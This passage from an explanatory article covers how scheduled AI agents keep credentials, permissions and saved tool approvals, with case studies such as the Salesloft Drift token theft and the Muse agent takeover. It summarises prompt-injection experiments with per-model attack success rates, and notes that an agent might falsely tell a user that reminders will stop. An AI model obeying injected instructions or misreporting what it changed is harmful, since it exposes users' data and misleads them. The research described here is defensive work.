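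If the vault keeps the tokens, an attacker who takes over the agent has to send every request through the vault. The attacker can read mail during the takeover but cannot copy a token to use later. A developer who notices the takeover can end the access immediately by shutting down the session.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In 2025 thieves stole many customers' tokens from Salesloft, which sells Drift, an AI chatbot for company websites. The customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their own customer records, and to other services such as email. Drift is not a scheduled agent, but its tokens gave it the same kind of standing access that an unattended run needs.

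According to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, Salesloft later confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen the OAuth tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the case, dates the use of the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves used Drift's tokens to get in and did not need a flaw in Salesforce. They counted each customer's accounts, users and support cases, exported large volumes of data, and then searched the data for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud.

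Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that the theft might have affected. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the thieves also had valid tokens for hundreds of other services that customers could connect to Salesloft, including Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI.

The thieves also read email, though from very few accounts. On 9 August they used tokens for an integration called Drift Email to get into some Google Workspace mailboxes. Larsen and colleagues stress that the thieves could reach only mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift. Individual consent therefore limited the damage. If Drift had held one credential for each company's entire mail system, the thieves could have read all the mail at those companies.

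The response was slower for some tokens than for others. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but Krebs on Security points out that it gave no indication that anyone had stolen the tokens. Google did not advise customers to treat every token in Drift as potentially compromised until 28 August. A customer who did only what the first notice asked would have replaced the Salesforce connection and left the others in place for another eight days.

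Rotation might have helped if the thieves took their copies by June and didn't use them until August, because a strict server would have cancelled each stolen copy when Drift next refreshed that token. Binding would have helped only if Salesloft had kept its keys somewhere the intruders couldn't reach. Neither would have made misuse easy to spot once the thieves had working tokens, since customers expected Drift to read their records. Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security, similarly says that related attacks often go undetected because the attacker stays within the user's existing access.

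### Muse and the token that controls the agent

Meta designed Muse, the personal agent it launched on 8 September 2026, so that the agent never holds the credentials for connected services. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes the design. Each user has a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud, with a credential store outside the part where the agent runs. A program called Sentinel approves the agent's requests and inserts the real token into each one as it leaves.

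On 21 September the security researcher Patrick Wardle published a way to take control of the agent without attacking this vault. Muse's new Mac app had an undocumented setting for the address where it sent the user's speech to be transcribed. Malware already running under the user's account could change the address to one of its own, and the app would then send the speech there along with the authentication token that controls the user's Muse agent. The malware needed no special permission from macOS. Wardle used a compromised session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it. The flaw also let malware insert instructions for the assistant, according to The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026).

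Meta removed the setting within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix. Meta stressed that an attacker already had to be running software on the Mac. That limits the attack, but Wardle replied, Columbus reports, that a remote attacker could get software running there by tricking the user into pasting in a command.

The credentials never left Meta's cloud during Wardle's demonstration. But someone who controls the agent may not need them, because Sentinel adds the real token to any agent request it approves. The demonstration did not include reading mail or using another connected service, and Sentinel's checks might have blocked some attempts. Even so, the agent's token could be nearly as useful to a thief as all the credentials in the vault, much like the worker's key at Auth0.

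Columbus also found that employers may not know what is in such a vault. If an employee gives Muse an API key instead of signing in through OAuth, the service has no OAuth grant to list. After the finance employee's transfer, a security team that checked only the list of connected OAuth applications would miss the key.

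## Permissions fixed at creation or checked when the run starts

A working credential lets Friday's run access the accounting and mail systems as the employee, but the employee's permissions there may have changed since Monday. The run could have the permissions the employee held when creating the job, the ones the employee holds when the run starts, or some combination of the two.

Suppose Wednesday's transfer moves the employee from payroll work to approving payments. The company removes access to the payroll records and adds the right to approve payments. Three lists of rights then matter on Friday:

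- C, the rights the employee held at creation: read invoices, delete invoices, send email, read payroll.
- F, the rights the employee holds when the run starts: read invoices, delete invoices, send email, approve payments.
- T, the rights the task needs: read invoices, send email.

### Four rules for Friday's run

A permission snapshot gives the run C, a saved copy of Monday's rights. A current-rights rule (re-evaluation) gives it F, the rights the scheduler looks up when the run starts. An overlap rule gives it C ∩ F, the rights on both lists. A task-limited overlap gives it C ∩ F ∩ T, the rights on both lists that the task needs.

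| Rule | Read invoices | Send email | Delete invoices | Read payroll | Approve payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot (C) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Current rights (F) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overlap (C ∩ F) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Task-limited overlap (C ∩ F ∩ T) | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The snapshot is predictable, since a job that had enough access on Monday still has enough on Friday. But after the transfer, the employee's agent can still open the payroll records that the employee no longer can. Someone who expected to lose access could schedule a run in advance to keep it.

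If the run uses the employee's current rights, it loses payroll access when the employee does, but it also gains the right to approve payments. The employee didn't have that right on Monday and so can't have meant to give it to the agent. Anyone who misled the invoice agent could now get a payment approved. Every promotion would also add permissions to all of a person's existing scheduled jobs, including forgotten ones.

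The overlap avoids both problems, because the run loses any permission the employee loses and never gains one that was missing at creation. But the overlap still includes permission to delete invoices, which the employee had before and after the transfer and which sending reminders never required. C and F both cover what a person needs for a whole job, so their overlap is usually much wider than one task requires.

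Limiting the overlap to the task removes the right to delete, but somebody has to write T, the list of rights the task needs. If the employee leaves one out, the run fails. T can also go out of date. If the company moves suppliers' addresses into a separate directory, the job needs a right that nobody listed on Monday.

A platform that keeps a task list can discard C if it refuses to save a list containing rights the creator lacks. Everything in T was then also in C at creation, so C ∩ F ∩ T is the same as F ∩ T. If somebody adds to T later, the platform needs C again or a new check.

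All four rules still let Friday's run send the emails that the employee no longer wants.

### A right removed and granted again

Suppose the reminders have been running for months when, in March, the company takes away the employee's right to delete invoices. In June it grants the right again for a two-week clean-up of duplicate records. During those two weeks, "delete invoices" is in both C and F, so the overlap includes it. The scheduler can't distinguish this from a right the employee has held all along, even though nobody considered the reminders when the company granted it again.

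Giving each grant its own version would solve this. C might contain "delete invoices, grant 12" and F might contain "delete invoices, grant 47". These entries are different, so the overlap excludes deletion until somebody approves it for the scheduled job.

Some permission systems already record most of what this requires. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Google services such as Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system saves each permission with the time it took effect and keeps successive versions in separate rows. It eventually deletes old versions, so to compare June's grant with the original, a scheduler would have to save the time the original took effect when the user created the job.

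A simpler method is to replace C with C ∩ F after every run. If the employee lacks a right at the time of a run, the job loses that right permanently, even if the employee later gets it back. This works for the March removal because the job runs on several Fridays before June. It fails if the company removes the right on a Monday and restores it that Thursday, because the job doesn't run in between.

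Versions also cause failures. If an administrator removes the employee from a group by mistake and adds them back an hour later, that creates a new grant, and the reminders stop. If the company reorganizes its groups, every grant may get a new version even though nobody's access has changed. Versions don't help when the reason for a right changes but the right stays in place.

### Old permissions applied to new content

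Zanzibar's designers were mainly concerned with what they call the "new enemy" problem. In one of their examples, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new material. If the system checks Bob's access against a copy of the list from before the removal, Bob can read the new material.

The problem can also arise when a server applies two permission changes in the wrong order. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a folder, and Charlie then moves documents into it, where they take on the folder's permissions. If a server has applied the move but not yet the removal, Bob can see the documents.

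Google keeps copies of its permission data in more than 30 places around the world so that checks are fast, and any copy may be a few seconds behind. Checking the very latest data every time would require slow communication between regions. Instead, Zanzibar makes sure that the permission data is at least as recent as the content:

1. When a user saves a change to a document, the application asks Zanzibar whether the user may make it. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a token, a "zookie", that encodes the time.
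2. The application stores the zookie with the new version of the document.
3. When somebody later tries to open the document, the application sends the zookie with its request, and Zanzibar must use permission data from that time or later.

In the example, Charlie's edit has a later timestamp than Bob's removal, so any check on the new version takes the removal into account. Most documents haven't changed in the last few seconds, so a nearby copy is usually recent enough. Pang and colleagues found that checks with zookies more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer ones.

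The new enemy problem is much worse for a scheduled run with a permission snapshot, because the snapshot gets older every week. Suppose that on Thursday, the day after the transfer, somebody adds a list of planned redundancies to the payroll records. Friday's run can read the list using Monday's permissions, even though the list didn't exist on Monday and the employee never had access to it. A snapshot therefore gives the run access to whatever people have since added to the same place, as well as to what the employee could once see.

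Looking up F when the run starts mostly fixes this, if the answer is current. If the scheduler caches permissions for an hour to save time, a run soon after the removal could still read the payroll records. There is little reason to take that risk with a weekly job, since nobody is waiting and a slower check does no harm.

### What the check costs

The check can be very quick. Zanzibar answers more than 95% of its checks within 10 milliseconds, while an agent may take minutes to write its emails. The bigger drawback is that the run relies on another service and can't safely start without its answer. Pang and colleagues give this as a reason for making Zanzibar highly available, because Google's services would have to refuse their users without explicit authorization.

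Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, with about two minutes of downtime a quarter. A typical company's permission service probably goes down more often. A scheduled run can tolerate a short outage better than a person can, since the scheduler can try again ten minutes later. But the run has to distinguish an outage from a refusal, or it may cancel a job that is still permitted. If it falls back on the last answer it received, it is again relying on a snapshot, and it can't check what has changed until the service recovers.

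Some runs will fail because the check correctly blocks them. If the transfer had also removed the employee's right to read invoices, the reminders should stop, but the suppliers would hear nothing and the employee's successor might not notice for weeks. A platform with a task list can at least compare T with F before the agent does anything and report which right is missing.

Several existing schedulers have trouble when access that worked at creation is missing later. In Apps Script, Google's tool for automating its office programs, a script that lacks authorization normally shows the user a dialog. A script started by a timer can't show the dialog, so it stops with an error. Google attributes many of these errors to timers that fire before the user has authorized the script or after the authorization has expired. The user has to open the script and run part of it by hand to see the dialog.

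Oracle describes a similar failure in its AI Data Platform, where a job can work whenever its author clicks "Run Now" and fail every time the scheduler starts it after 24 hours. The manual run can use the author's session, but the scheduled run fails if the author never saved a credential.

Reporting the failure may also require a permission. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, has a service for timed jobs called EventBridge Scheduler, which can put failed jobs in a separate queue for inspection. According to AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon EventBridge Scheduler*, if jobs are failing but this queue stays empty, the scheduler probably lacks permission to write to it. A company that monitored only the queue would miss these failures.

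### How older schedulers chose

Software had to settle these questions long before AI agents. Most of the systems below save whose rights a job will use, then look up those rights at each run. This is the current-rights rule, although that person is not always the job's creator.

#### Database procedures

A database can store a procedure, a small program that users run by name. Suppose the head of finance writes one that lists unpaid invoices, and a junior colleague runs it. The procedure can read whatever the head of finance can if it has definer's rights, but only what the junior colleague can if it has invoker's rights. Oracle's database uses definer's rights by default, according to Oracle's *Invoker's Rights and Definer's Rights (AUTHID Property)*.

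Oracle's *Managing Security for Definer's Rights and Invoker's Rights* explains that the database checks the owner's privileges when a definer's rights procedure runs, so they are not fixed at creation. If the head of finance owns the procedure and loses access to the invoices, the procedure loses access too, no matter who runs it.

A timed job has no invoker, so it needs somebody else's rights. In MySQL, another database, timed jobs are called events, and users need a separate privilege to create them. Oracle's *MySQL 9.6 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.6* states that revoking this privilege from a user doesn't delete or disable the events the user has already created. Konstantin Osipov gave the reasoning in a 2006 comment on Hristov's bug report, *Bug #20319 Events not migrated when user is renamed with RENAME USER*. Osipov argued that the privilege covers only creating and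 deleting events, and that an existing event relies on other privileges when it runs.

The right to schedule a job is separate from the rights the job uses, and a company can withdraw either without affecting the other. Gulutzan (2006) argued in the bug report *Bug #16424 Events* that the database should cancel an event when an administrator deletes the user whose privileges it runs on, since those privileges no longer exist. According to the current manual, however, deleting the user does not delete the event.

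#### Java threads

Java comes closer to a snapshot. When code creates an ordinary thread (a sequence of work that runs alongside others in a program), Java captures the creator's access context and uses it to limit what the thread may do, according to OpenJDK's *Remove thread text from Subject.current*. Without this limit, restricted code could escape its restrictions by creating a new thread.

When a Java thread is created, its saved context records which code was involved in creating it. When the program later checks a permission, Java applies the security policy in effect at that time to the saved context, according to the reference page *AccessControlContext*. An administrator who tightens the policy can therefore restrict a thread that already exists.

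Inheriting the creator's context suited threads that did one piece of work for their creator and ended. Many servers now keep a pool of threads and reuse them for new work, so a thread may keep the context of the request that first created it while serving unrelated ones. JBoss' *WFLY 2440*, a task in the issue tracker for the WildFly server, points out that the original justification makes less sense for these threads. Virtual threads, a newer and lighter kind, don't inherit the context. A scheduled run is much like a pooled thread, since the session that created it may have ended months ago.

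#### Google Apps Script and GitHub Actions

According to Google, a timed script in Apps Script runs as the user who created its trigger. The script reads and writes with the creator's access, even if colleagues edit the same spreadsheet. The creator can withdraw that access in their Google account settings. Administrators can set how often users must sign in to Google Cloud, but Google does not apply that interval to these scripts.

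Apps Script also has something like an overlap between fixed and current permissions. The user approves a set of scopes, and the script needs new approval if somebody changes the code to use another Google service. The approved scopes stay the same until then, but the files they cover can change. If a colleague shares a payments spreadsheet with the employee on Thursday, a script that already has access to all the employee's spreadsheets can presumably open it on Friday.

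GitHub Actions runs automated jobs on code, and GitHub associates each scheduled job with a user, the "actor". Removing the actor from the organization doesn't stop the job, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. Whether the job keeps running depends on whether the actor's GitHub account is still active. If a company manages its employees' accounts, closing an account stops the jobs associated with it. But a contractor with a personal GitHub account keeps that account after leaving, so the job keeps running under the contractor's name.

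The actor can also change as a side effect of other work. A user who switches the repository's default branch becomes the actor for its scheduled jobs, perhaps without knowing the jobs exist. Notifications go to whoever last changed the job's timing, so if that was a contractor who has since left, nobody else may be notified when the job fails.

#### AWS EventBridge Scheduler

EventBridge Scheduler runs each schedule with the permissions of a role, not those of the schedule's creator. A role is a named set of permissions that a service can take on. AWS's *Using identity-based policies in EventBridge Scheduler* shows that a user needs PassRole, the permission to attach the role, to create or change a schedule.

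AWS checks whether a user has the PassRole permission when they create a resource with a role or give it a new one, according to AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles*. For most services, it doesn't check again when the service uses the role. When a scheduled job runs, the scheduler takes on the role and can do whatever the role allows that day. The job can't use a permission that an administrator has removed from the role, but it still runs with the role if the employee who attached it has lost PassRole or left the company.

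A job can therefore have rights that its creator never had. In an example from AWS, Alice is not allowed to use Amazon's file storage, but if she can attach a role that is, the service can use the storage on her behalf. In the invoice example's terms, the role's rights may lie outside both C and F. The only protection is the check on which roles a person may attach.

In most cases, AWS recommends against letting a user attach every role. But its sample policy for creating schedules lets users attach any role in the account to the scheduler. Although a role works with the scheduler only if the role's settings name the scheduler as trusted, a company that copied the sample would still let everyone who can create schedules use every role that any other schedule uses.

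### Agents with a permission ceiling

Some agent products keep the older separation between the right to schedule a job and the rights the job uses. Gumloop, a service for building agents, checks only whether the person who created a trigger can still read the agent, according to its *What Happens to Existing Triggers When I Change an Agent Collaborator's Role?*, updated in May 2026. Gumloop deletes the trigger immediately if the owner removes that person from the agent, but if the owner only changes their role from editor to viewer, the trigger keeps running on their credentials. Viewers can't pause or delete triggers, so the person can no longer stop a job that uses their own account.

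WorkOS now offers something closer to the task-limited overlap. It used to tell developers that a personal agent with its user's key could do everything the user could, including issue refunds. In *Your AI agent shouldn't inherit your admin's permissions* (2026), it introduced a "blueprint" for each kind of agent, which lists all the permissions that kind of agent can have. When an agent acts for a user, it gets only the permissions that are in both the blueprint and the user's own set.

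In WorkOS's example, a vice president of sales can read and change customer records, send email and change billing. The blueprint for a sales agent allows it to read customer records and send email, so an agent working for the vice president can do only those two things. When a support representative who can only read customer records starts the same agent, it can only read those records.

This is F ∩ T, with the blueprint as T. For the invoice job it gives the same result as the task-limited overlap, because everything the task needs was already in C. The results differ if the blueprint is broader than the creator's original rights. Suppose the company writes one blueprint for all its finance agents and includes permission to approve payments. On Monday the employee's agent can't approve any, because the employee can't. After the transfer it can, although nobody has changed the agent or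 its instructions. Keeping C or using a separate blueprint for the invoice job would have prevented that.

WorkOS recalculates the agent's permissions each time the agent renews its access token. With the five-minute tokens in the example, an agent loses a right within five minutes of the user losing it, even mid-run. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) goes further and recommends an authorization decision at every tool call.

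But the combined limit isn't really available to a job that runs while its user is away. To start an agent on a user's behalf, the developer's server must present that user's access token, and the agent can't renew its own access once the user's session ends. The example blueprint also limits the chain of renewals to 24 hours, so an agent the employee started on Monday would have stopped long before Friday.

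WorkOS has a second kind of agent, which acts as itself and needs no user. It has all the permissions in the blueprint, or T alone. The Friday reminders could run this way, and they would continue even if the employee lost the right to read invoices. The company may want that if it sees the reminders as the finance department's work rather than the employee's. But if the blueprint grants too much by mistake, no user's permissions will limit what the agent can do.

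Runlayer, which controls agents' access to tools, can apply both limits without the user present. According to Runlayer's *Agent Accounts*, a user delegates authority to an agent. While that delegation lasts, the agent's software can request a token for the user by giving their ID or email address. Runlayer checks each tool call against the agent's policies and the user's policies, so a Friday run could do only what both sets of policies allow, even if the employee hadn't signed in since Monday. For scheduled tasks, though, Runlayer suggests tokens that carry only the agent's own authority.

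The agent's software can request a token with just an email address, so the agent's secret is presumably as valuable to a thief as Auth0's worker key. Runlayer's optional strict mode rejects these email-only requests and accepts only proof of identity from the agent's own login application, but an unattended run may not have that proof.

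## Tool approvals saved for later runs

If an employee clicks "always allow" on Monday, the agent's software saves a rule and checks each action the agent proposes in Friday's run against it. How much the click permits depends on what the software saved and how it matches later actions to the rule.

### From a click to a rule

When Claude Code, a coding agent, needs permission to run `npm test`, the command that starts a project's tests, the user can approve it once or choose "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test \*". The asterisk stands for any further text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves the second choice in a settings file in the code repository and applies it to every future session there. An approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends.

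Codex saves its rules per user rather than per project. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, when a user adds a command to the allow list, Codex writes it to a file in the user's home folder "so future runs can skip the prompt".

Zhang and colleagues traced eight agents' source code from the point where a user approves an action to the point where the software checks a later one. They confirmed what they found by changing one detail of an action at a time and seeing whether the agent asked again. Four of the eight save an approval as a rule that later sessions can reuse, but they keep different amounts of the command. Suppose a user approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes who may read or edit one file:

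| Agent | What it saves | What it later allows without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The tool, "shell" | Any shell command, including one that deletes files |
| Gemini CLI | The program, `chmod` | Any `chmod` command, on any file |
| Codex | The first word or words of the command | Any command that begins the same way |
| OpenCode | The exact command | The same command, in the same project |

According to goose's *Managing Tool Permissions*, users choose "Always Allow", "Ask Before" or "Never Allow" for each tool, so a saved choice applies to later calls to that tool. In Cline and Continue, the user changes a general setting instead. OpenHands keeps an approval for the current conversation, and Aider saves refusals.

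A rule that matches the start of a command can be narrow or very broad, depending on where it stops. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends rules such as `cargo test`, which runs one kind of test, over rules such as `python`, which would allow any program written in Python. Longer rules can be just as broad. Anthropic warns that a rule for `devbox run`, which starts other commands in a prepared environment, covers whatever comes after it, including a command to delete files. If someone joins a dangerous command to an approved one, both companies' software splits the two and checks each separately.

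### What the rule leaves out

A user who approves a command usually has a reason for it and can see which project it will affect. Zhang and colleagues found that the rule Codex saves doesn't include the task, the project or the reason, so it also applies when the user opens a different project. When a command matches a saved rule, Codex also runs it outside the sandbox. In a test on temporary files, the sandbox blocked a write outside the project folder, but the mode that Codex selects after a match allowed it.

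On Monday the employee approved one test email to a familiar address, when the invoice list contained only real suppliers. If the agent's software matches approvals by tool alone, the saved rule allows the agent to send any email.

Even a rule that approves one exact command doesn't cover the contents of the files the command uses. `npm test` runs whatever the project's configuration file currently defines as its tests. If somebody edits that file, the same command starts a different program and the rule still matches. Zhang and colleagues describe consent in these systems as "lossily compiled", meaning the software turns a decision made in context into a rule that keeps only part of that context.

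### How quickly saved approvals add up

Zhang and colleagues measured how far ordinary work widens what an agent can do without asking. They took tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs, and built up the rules that approvals on those tasks would leave behind. They then tested the rules on actions from other tasks. Their measure covers only actions that would have needed approval at the start:

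Pr(allowed after *h* tasks | not allowed at the start)

In Goose this share reached 100% after a single task. In Gemini CLI it was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. In Codex and OpenCode it rose slowly throughout, to 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

The Goose figure presumably reflects the kind of work as well as how Goose matches saved approvals. Nearly all command-line jobs need the shell, so approving one command covers the rest. An invoice agent with separate tools for reading mail, sending mail and paying bills would gain permissions one tool at a time. Codex and OpenCode had almost equal figures even though OpenCode matches more narrowly, which suggests that how often people repeat the same commands matters too.

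### Attacks with and without saved approvals

Extra permissions are most dangerous when somebody misleads the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 508 cases from AgentDojo, which simulates banking, Slack, travel and office tools. In each case, the agent reads content that contains an outsider's instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. They tested six language models by applying the matching rules they had found to the simulated tools, rather than running complete products.

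The agent always had permission for the actions that the user's current task required. In some conditions it also had approvals from up to 64 earlier, harmless tasks. The researchers chose those tasks without checking whether the approvals would help the attack. The software withheld any action that had no permission.

Without earlier approvals, no attack succeeded on any model, partly because the test was designed so that the harmful action was never part of the user's task and nobody was there to approve it by mistake. The table shows the results with approvals from 64 earlier tasks, under three kinds of matching. Once an email to one supplier has been approved, whole-tool matching allows email to anyone, scope matching allows email to any address at that supplier's company, and exact matching allows email only to the same address.

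| Model | Attempted the harmful action (whole-tool matching) | Attack success, whole tool | Attack success, scope | Attack success, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.6% | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.2% | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4% | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

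An attack succeeds only if the model attempts the harmful action, the software allows it without asking, and the action works. For GPT-4.1 with whole-tool matching, the rates for these three steps were 0.408, 0.995 and 0.687, which multiply to an attack success rate of about 0.279. The rate at which the software allows the action without asking is zero with no earlier approvals, but it was at least 98% for every model after 64 tasks. Most models attempted the harmful action about as often as before, and Gemini less often. The saved approvals therefore did harm by removing a check rather than by prompting more attempts, since the model has no access to the list of rules.

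Rates for Llama and Claude were near zero because the models rarely attempted the harmful action, so the approval system would have had almost nothing to stop. Claude attempted it in one of the 508 cases. After 64 tasks, the software let that attempt through, but it didn't achieve the attacker's goal. The researchers used one fixed wording for the attack, and a different attack might produce more attempts. The higher rates may also overstate the risk with current models, since GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. But attacks still succeeded in 11.4% of cases with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which reached general release in August 2026.

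Narrower matching helped a great deal but did not solve the whole problem. An exact rule limits who receives a message, but not why the agent sends it or what it contains. If an outsider got the invoice agent to send a salary list to an approved supplier's address, the message would still match the rule.

### The same command with a different effect

Zhang and colleagues also ran 55 live cases on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, using the products' real approval systems. In each case, they changed something the approved command depended on, such as the program it started, a script's contents, a software library or a configuration file, but left the command itself the same. A harmless marker file stood in for the damage. They ran every case five times with approvals saved from earlier legitimate work and five times without them.

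Saved approvals raised the attack success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. Goose did worse with them in four of the five kinds of change and Gemini CLI in three, while Codex showed only limited increases. In one Goose case, the user's task required running a test script, and the saved approval contained only the word "shell". After the researchers altered the script, Goose asked before running it if there was no saved approval, but ran it without asking in all five repetitions if there was one.

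The average does not estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only the 55 of 133 candidates in which a change demonstrably altered what the command did. The increases were largest when script contents changed (30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose), but only two cases involved such changes.

### Which results apply to scheduled runs

Neither these experiments nor the tests of the remedies below used scheduled runs. Zhang and colleagues mention scheduled agents only as a reason software saves approvals.

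The findings about matching should also apply to scheduled sessions that use the same rules as ordinary ones. OpenAI suggests using Codex rules to let automations run chosen commands outside the sandbox. Anthropic's desktop tasks follow both the user's general allow rules and the approvals on the tasks' own panel.

The live cases are especially relevant because weeks may pass between the approval and the run. In that time colleagues edit scripts and update libraries, and nobody looks at the project before the job starts.

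The growth figures apply less directly to a weekly job, because it repeats one task. Approvals saved only for that job should build up more slowly than approvals from 64 different tasks. But if the job shares a rule file with the user's daily work, it also gets all the approvals saved during that work.

The result of zero without saved approvals may apply better to scheduled runs than to ordinary sessions. A person at the screen might approve a harmful action by mistake, but an unattended run that needs a person's approval stalls or fails. In products where a second model reviews actions, such as Claude Code's cloud tasks, the outcome would also depend on that model.

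### Permissions that end with a subtask

An agent often needs a file or tool for only part of a job. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and removes a permission when the subtask that justified it ends. In one example, the agent has to add a time limit to a piece of software:

1. The agent starts with access to one source file, its test file and the command that runs the test.
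2. It finds that it must also change a second file and requests access. A written contract for the task lists that file as available on request, so PORTICO issues a temporary handle for it.
3. The agent reads and edits the second file through the handle.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the agent's options.
5. If the agent tries to use the old handle, PORTICO refuses.

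The agent can't access a file that the contract leaves out, and it can't keep a permission by claiming that it still has work to do. PORTICO acts only on events from trusted sources, such as a test that PORTICO started or a decision by an authenticated person.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never removed them. Both versions completed all 10 runs and stayed within the task. When the agent later tried to reuse a permission, PORTICO blocked all 10 attempts, while the other version allowed them all. In a separate test, the agent tried six times to write through an old handle. PORTICO again blocked every attempt, and the other version allowed every one. Every test included an attempt at reuse, so the results show that removal works but not how often an agent would misuse an old permission.

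Removing permissions reduced the number of completed runs. On a wider set of coding tasks, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, while a fixed list of permissions completed 180. In another comparison, on real code repositories, it completed 31 of 42 runs, compared with all 42 when permissions were not removed. Some contracts ended a permission too early or provided no way to restore it.

The invoice job could use a similar contract. If a supplier's address were missing, the run could open the company directory, find the address and then lose access. Nobody would have to be present, because the company would have written the rule in advance. But if the permission ended too early, nobody would be there to restore it, and some suppliers would get no reminder. PORTICO covers only tools that the agent reaches through it, and a call already in progress when a permission ends needs a further check.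 Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long the contracts take to write.

### Permissions that end with the task

Other systems base permissions on the user's current task instead of old approvals. In Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the task and writes a list of permitted actions, with limits on details such as the recipient of a message. Ordinary program code then checks every action against the list.

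The model can propose changes to the list as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether each change adds any permissions. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect automatically. For the invoice job, the list might allow email to anyone at first, then only to the suppliers on the invoices once the agent has read them.

Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues automatically approved every addition to the model's permission list in that test. When a person reviewed the lists, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes added permissions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make. An unattended run could refuse all additions, the safest automatic setting tested, but a job that needed a new permission might then fail. A vague task can also lead the model to write too broad a list in the first place.

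A company could have a person write the list instead. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests this approach, using a reviewed file that lists the actions and resources allowed for each task and that the model can't add to. That would suit a weekly job, because the same list could serve every run.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a design that limits the permission further. The user signs the text of a task, and each service works out for itself which requests to expect. Suppose the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account. Chase's language model translates the text into a short program, and ordinary code derives the expected payment from it. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't change the figure. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi. It asks the user before paying $101 or paying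 anyone else. The permission ends when the task is complete.

In tests on 100 fully specified tasks, PAuth never prompted the user and blocked all 634 requests that fell outside the tasks. With the tasks' original wording, 29 of the 100 led to a question because the text didn't specify a detail, such as which Slack channels were "necessary" for a new colleague.

PAuth requires fewer approvals than approving every request separately, but more than saving approvals for later tasks. Of the tasks Sharma and colleagues used, 44 needed at least three requests, and with PAuth the user approves the task once. Zhang and colleagues compare PAuth with saved approvals. With PAuth, an action that the user approved last week needs approval again in the next task. They tested only this requirement for new approval, not the rest of the design, and attack success was zero for all six models. It was also zero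 when they discarded all earlier approvals, and at most 0.9% with Progent's starting lists.

The Friday reminders would be awkward under PAuth. No service can predict the exact words a language model will write, so a reminder in the agent's own words would presumably need the employee's approval before it went out. A fixed template, with names and amounts from the accounting system, might avoid that, but the employee would still have to sign a new task every week. One signed instruction covering every Friday would remove the weekly signature, but it would remain valid after Wednesday's transfer.

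## What stops when a user withdraws permission

On Thursday, the day after the transfer, the employee remembers the Friday reminders and decides to stop them. Most ways of cancelling the job affect only the schedule, only the credentials or only the saved approvals.

### Ways to call off the job

| What the employee does | What stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to stop | Whatever the agent then changes | The schedule, if the agent can't edit it or doesn't; all credentials |
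| Pauses the schedule | New runs, until somebody resumes it | A run already under way; credentials and saved approvals |
| Deletes the schedule | New runs of that job | A run already under way; the connected accounts; colleagues' copies of the job |
| Removes a saved approval | Later actions that relied on it to go ahead without asking | The credential, which the mail service still accepts |
| Disconnects the mailbox | New access tokens for mail | The schedule; the current access token, perhaps until it expires; the accounting connection |
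| Revokes one token | That token, and perhaps others from the same consent | Other tokens and API keys |
| Leaves the company | Sign-in to the company account, and usually the runs that depend on it | Jobs on shared or personal accounts; API keys |

Telling the agent to stop takes the least effort, but it works only if the agent can change the schedule and does so. In Claude Code's desktop version, the agent can pause a task but can't delete it. If the employee types "please stop these" into last Friday's session, that session may have no way to change the schedule, and the model could still reply that the reminders will stop.

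An employee who wants to end both the job and its access has to delete the schedule and disconnect the mailbox. If the employee only disconnects the mailbox and reconnects it months later for another purpose, the reminders could start going out again, unless the product has switched the schedule off.

Some of the agent's work may continue even after the employee leaves the company. The reminders continue if a colleague in IT set them up on a shared mailbox. An API key that the employee pasted into the agent's settings also works until somebody cancels it at the service that issued it.

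### How OAuth cancels a token

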